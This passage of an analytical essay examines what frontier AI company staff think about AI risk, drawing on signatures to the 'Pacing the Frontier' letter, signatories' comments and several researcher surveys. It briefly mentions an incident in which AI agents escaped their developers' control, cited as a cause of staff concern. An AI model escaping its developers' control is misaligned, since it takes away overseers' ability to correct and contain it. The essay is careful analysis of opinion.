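If the signatures are sincere, the share of employees who signed is the minimum level of support for the text. At Anthropic, support could therefore be anywhere from roughly one employee in ten to nearly everyone. People who did not sign may have disagreed, but they may also have missed the letter, wanted a stronger one or preferred to stay out of politics. For DeepMind, even the minimum is uncertain because of the mismatch between signatories and headcount.

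Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's, but its staff aren't necessarily three times as worried. Anthropic's chief executive and four other co-founders signed, which probably made it easier for their employees to sign. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the companies signed. This fits Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff are more concerned, but the organisers may have approached well-known people first.

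### The range of views behind one text

Seventy of the launch-day signatories added personal comments, all of which are in akrolsmir's copy. Some went much further than the statement. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down to survive. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An operations manager at Anthropic called building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

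Other signatories had doubts about slowing down at all. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good if handled carelessly. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a sudden reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". But he thought some capabilities might already justify pacing because they can be used for both good and harm.

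Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, though he thought it could become so within a couple of years. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, but that the chance of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for.

The signature count does not distinguish between the views of Gao and Hadfield, who both believe that society may one day need to slow AI development and should prepare a way to do it. The comments cannot show how many signatories lean towards each one's view, because only 6% of signatories commented, and people with strong or unusual opinions may have been more likely to do so.

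Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories. He said they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Clyde's comment shows that this description does not fit everyone.

### From 13 names to more than 1,300

*Pacing the Frontier* gathered about a hundred times as many names as *A Right to Warn*. Greater worry may explain some of that growth. One Google engineer who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years called the recent pace of progress "a shock", and an Anthropic researcher wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected a year earlier. The Hugging Face breach had also just given staff an example of AI agents escaping their developers' control.

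The number of signatories would probably have risen between 2024 and 2026 even if nobody had changed their mind. The 2024 signatories accused their employers of avoiding oversight and asked them to tolerate leaks. The 2026 signatories asked the government to prepare for a possible future problem, a request that many more people could accept.

Signing had also become much safer, so worried employees were more likely to speak publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI employees who signed in 2026 were agreeing with the company rather than challenging it, as those who signed in 2024 had done.

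ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Roughly a third of the Google signatories on the launch-day list were anonymous, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and under a fifth at OpenAI. Google's silence may have made its staff more cautious. But Meta did not comment either, and under a fifth of its signatories were anonymous, so the employer's position cannot be the whole explanation. Some Anthropic employees withheld their names even though their chief executive had signed.

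### Whether the letters serve the companies' interests

Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* suspected that the companies were using it for their own ends. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* describes the charge that established labs present rules as caution to keep competitors out. Researchers call the broader danger regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for private advantage. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that regulatory capture could undermine the safety and fairness of AI regulation, though they consider industry participation important to policymaking.

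OpenAI's part in the wording gives the suspicion some basis. The companies also gained a reputation for responsibility without promising to do anything. Employees who own equity share their employer's financial interests, even if they are not executives. But *Pacing the Frontier* contains no rules, so nobody can yet say whether any that result from it would favour the large labs. Tools for pacing the frontier would also restrict the leading companies first.

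The charge does not fit the other letters well. *A Right to Warn* aimed to make it easier for staff to criticise their employers, and 37 people backed SB 1047 against their employers' position. Even in 2026, Meta's staff had no clear company line to follow. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

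Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that a company that stopped alone would fall behind while its competitors carried on, and the danger would be much the same. David Krueger similarly told Canadian MPs that he thought the chief executives were scared of what they were about to build and wanted something to "defuse the race", but generally did not believe this was possible (openparliament.ca).

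Competition does not excuse a company's failure to take smaller steps, even if it explains why the company might not stop alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Anthropic did this without waiting for its competitors, though the commitment did not require it to slow down.

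A more cynical possibility is that companies can safely ask for a slowdown because they expect governments to refuse. The Trump administration had already argued that international AI governance would weaken the United States against China. In September, Trump rejected the chief executives' own calls to slow down, and China's government called them fearmongering. This possibility makes the letter weaker evidence of what the executives would do if governments agreed. It matters less for a recruiter or an engineer, who had no strategy to protect. But employees gave up little by signing when the company approved, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation that gives up equity.

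### Whether the text understates what signatories believe

In a clause-by-clause response that Mowshowitz reproduced, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, criticised the statement for "softpedaling". The signatories opened by writing that a dramatically better future was possible but "not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a technology that experts give anywhere from a 2% to a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, he argued, officials would close it immediately.

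He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A politician might take it to mean security failures like the Hugging Face breach, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He would have preferred the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks the drafters were right to make it so. People can support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is or whether it is time to slow down.

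Soares is right about some signatories. Gao and Clyde plainly hold stronger views than the statement expresses, as does Evan Hubinger, who signed in July and publicly backed Coxon's warning in September. But others, such as Hadfield and Sawyer, signed because the request was so limited. A stronger text would have represented Gao's views better but probably lost Hadfield's signature. Mowshowitz expects that the word "stop" alone would have driven away many others.

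## Surveys and interviews that reach staff who have not spoken out

People who resign or sign a letter choose to come forward, whereas researchers running a survey or interview study choose whom to approach. They ask everyone the same questions and often promise anonymity, so an employee who would never sign a letter may still be willing to answer.

Some staff will decline a survey or interview, and they may differ from those who take part. Someone who worries about AI has more reason to spend an hour discussing it than someone who thinks the subject is silly and may just delete the invitation. But researchers can at least count how many people declined, whereas nobody knows how many employees thought about resigning over AI risk and stayed.

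### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about automated AI research with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at frontier companies (defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five worked for large technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits. Participants were anonymous and could review their quotes before publication.

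Twenty of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Participants raised the concentration of power in six interviews, and unemployment or people becoming irrelevant in six, so a participant could call automated research a severe risk without expecting it to kill anyone.

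At least six of the 11 current and former frontier company staff were among the 20, because only five participants were not. The number is probably higher, because the participants who expressed little concern were mostly academics.

Sixteen of the 25 participants expressed doubts, on technical grounds, that automated research would lead to explosive growth. At least 11 of those 16 must also have ranked automated research among the most severe risks. One scientist at a frontier company expected the change to be gradual and said it was already under way. Staff can therefore worry about automated research, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did, without predicting sudden, runaway growth.

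Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through small improvements, while academics were more sceptical and more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. All the participants at frontier companies said their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One said that even people at the labs who don't believe in AGI have these discussions, and that leaders encourage the discussions. These reports support Jacob Coxon's account of frequent conversations about risk, and came from different people a year before his. By contrast, a PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea in a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

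Participants disagreed about what causes this divide. A former frontier company scientist attributed it to first-hand experience, saying that people inside the labs had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Lab participants also described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. Participants who were more sceptical added that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, because researchers would have to question the same people before and after they joined a lab.

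Field and colleagues' recruiting methods probably favoured people interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through referrals from earlier participants or contacts from MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. Seven had written papers that the team found by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight came from conference workshops on related topics. The team tried to offset this bias by asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

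Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and that only one author identified the themes in the transcripts. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions into the categories shown in their charts. All 11 current and former frontier staff in the sample were research scientists, so the study does not cover the companies' lawyers, recruiters or sales staff.

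Seven current employees would be too few to show how widely a view is held, even if Field and colleagues had chosen them at random. If 65% of a company's researchers held a view, all seven people in a random sample would share it about one time in twenty. Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did, which is some evidence of what a larger group thinks. However, people tend to talk most with colleagues who share their interests, so they may overestimate how much everyone else agrees.

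### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic reached far more employees in August 2026, when it polled its own staff and 1,334 people from every department answered. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of 10,980 US adults.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
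| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The survey covered five topics, according to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*: what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it saves, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The question on unemployment was the closest to one about danger, and none concerned catastrophe.

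An employee who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might look forward to new medicines, fear losing control of the technology, or both. But the survey weakens the explanation that most staff are silent because they think powerful AI is a long way off. Nearly everyone at Anthropic who answered expects it within about four years.

The number of answers alone does not show what share of Anthropic's staff took part. By Andrew Trask's LinkedIn headcount, 1,334 people would be about 24% of the company. If all of them answered the Nobel question, the share of the whole staff that agrees could be from 22% to 98%, depending on the views of those who did not take part.

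The low end of that range is implausible, since few people would skip a poll because they doubted that AI could win a Nobel Prize. Extrapolating from a question about extinction would be riskier, because worried staff might be especially keen to answer it, or might skip it to keep their views from their employer.

Park also reports that Anthropic did not weight the staff answers, so departments with more respondents counted for more. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, so some unsure employees may have guessed. Members of the public did have that option, and between 12% and 21% chose it, depending on the question.

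In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in how they think the labour market works. That matches the former frontier scientist's explanation for the divide with academia. The selection effect that other participants described would also fit.

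Anthropic has also used a staff survey in a formal risk assessment. It asked 16 employees to judge what Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could do. It relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and argued from this that the risk of the model automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one of the 16 never directly answered a key question.

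### Two surveys of AI researchers in general

Surveys that do ask about catastrophe mostly reach researchers who don't work at frontier companies. Two of the largest seem to contradict each other.

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the responses, from about 4% of the people invited. The paper's reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey.

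They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, so at most 7% named either these or existential risk. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, only 9% thought the risks were greater.

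For the other, older survey, AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, invited about 20,000 AI researchers in 2023 and received answers from 2,778. It asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

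These results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked for a probability, so people had to give a number even if they had never worried about extinction. The UCL team asked for a single worry, so people could name only their biggest one. The five invented researchers below could have answered both surveys.

| Researcher | Chance of extinction or similar | Greatest worry |
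|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Companies exaggerate what AI can do |
| B | 1% | Extinction, because nothing could be worse |
| C | 5% | Misinformation, because it is already doing harm |
| D | 5% | Job losses, because they seem almost certain |
| E | 10% | Criminals using AI |

Their median probability is 5%, but only one of the five names extinction as the greatest worry, and that person thinks extinction is very unlikely. People choose a worry by considering how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether anyone can prevent it, so a reader can't infer either answer from the other.

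Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by saying that the survey "suggests not". That goes further than the survey question allows. The 3% figure shows that existential risk was not most researchers' main worry, but it does not show that the other 97% were unconcerned, just as the 7% figure for jobs does not show that 93% were relaxed about unemployment.

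Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them had been written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support alarm.

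The extinction question, as O'Donovan and colleagues quote it, contains no such assumption, so that part of his objection weakens the 5% figure less. His refusal may matter more, because if many sceptics declined for the same reason, those who answered were more worried than the field as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

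The same concern applies to the interviews by Field and colleagues, who asked people about the risks of automated research after a long conversation on the subject. Fewer interviewees might have named automated research if the first question had been what worried them most about AI.

### Why these surveys cannot stand in for company staff

In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked for universities or research organisations, and 23% worked in industry or government. O'Donovan and colleagues compared people's worries by sector, but their industry group includes firms of every kind, so it would not separate out staff at the frontier companies. AI Impacts found participants through papers at major conferences and in journals, so staff who do not publish, such as recruiters, had little or no chance of being invited.

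Employment does seem to affect some opinions. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of the UCL survey's industry respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely to want companies to get the creators' permission first. Industry staff have a financial interest in both this question and whether governments slow AI down.

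The contrast is sharper on how far AI will go. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The 76% and the 91% are not directly comparable, because AGI is a broader achievement than one Nobel-level discovery and the association's members answered before Anthropic's staff did. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume frontier staff think like other AI researchers.

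A more recent survey suggests that AI researchers in general have become more worried. More than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). This figure would include both someone who wants companies to take a few more months over safety tests and someone who wants a permanent ban. How much weight it deserves also depends on how the survey found its participants, because people who want a slowdown may be keener to answer. The result may also not hold for people whose salaries and equity depend on frontier development.

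None of these surveys measures views on catastrophe in a representative sample of staff from several frontier companies, and no other published survey appears to do so. Such a survey could test Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff are more concerned than junior staff. It would need to record each person's job and seniority, and include separate questions about the probability of catastrophe, the person's greatest worry and the policies they support. An outside organisation would have to collect the answers so that employers could not see who gave which answers.

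The main obstacle is that only the companies have complete staff lists, so a random sample would require their cooperation. An outsider could recruit people through LinkedIn or personal contacts, but would face the same problems as Field and colleagues. A single company could start by surveying its own staff. Anthropic collected its 1,334 answers in four days, and could have added a question about catastrophe with little extra effort.
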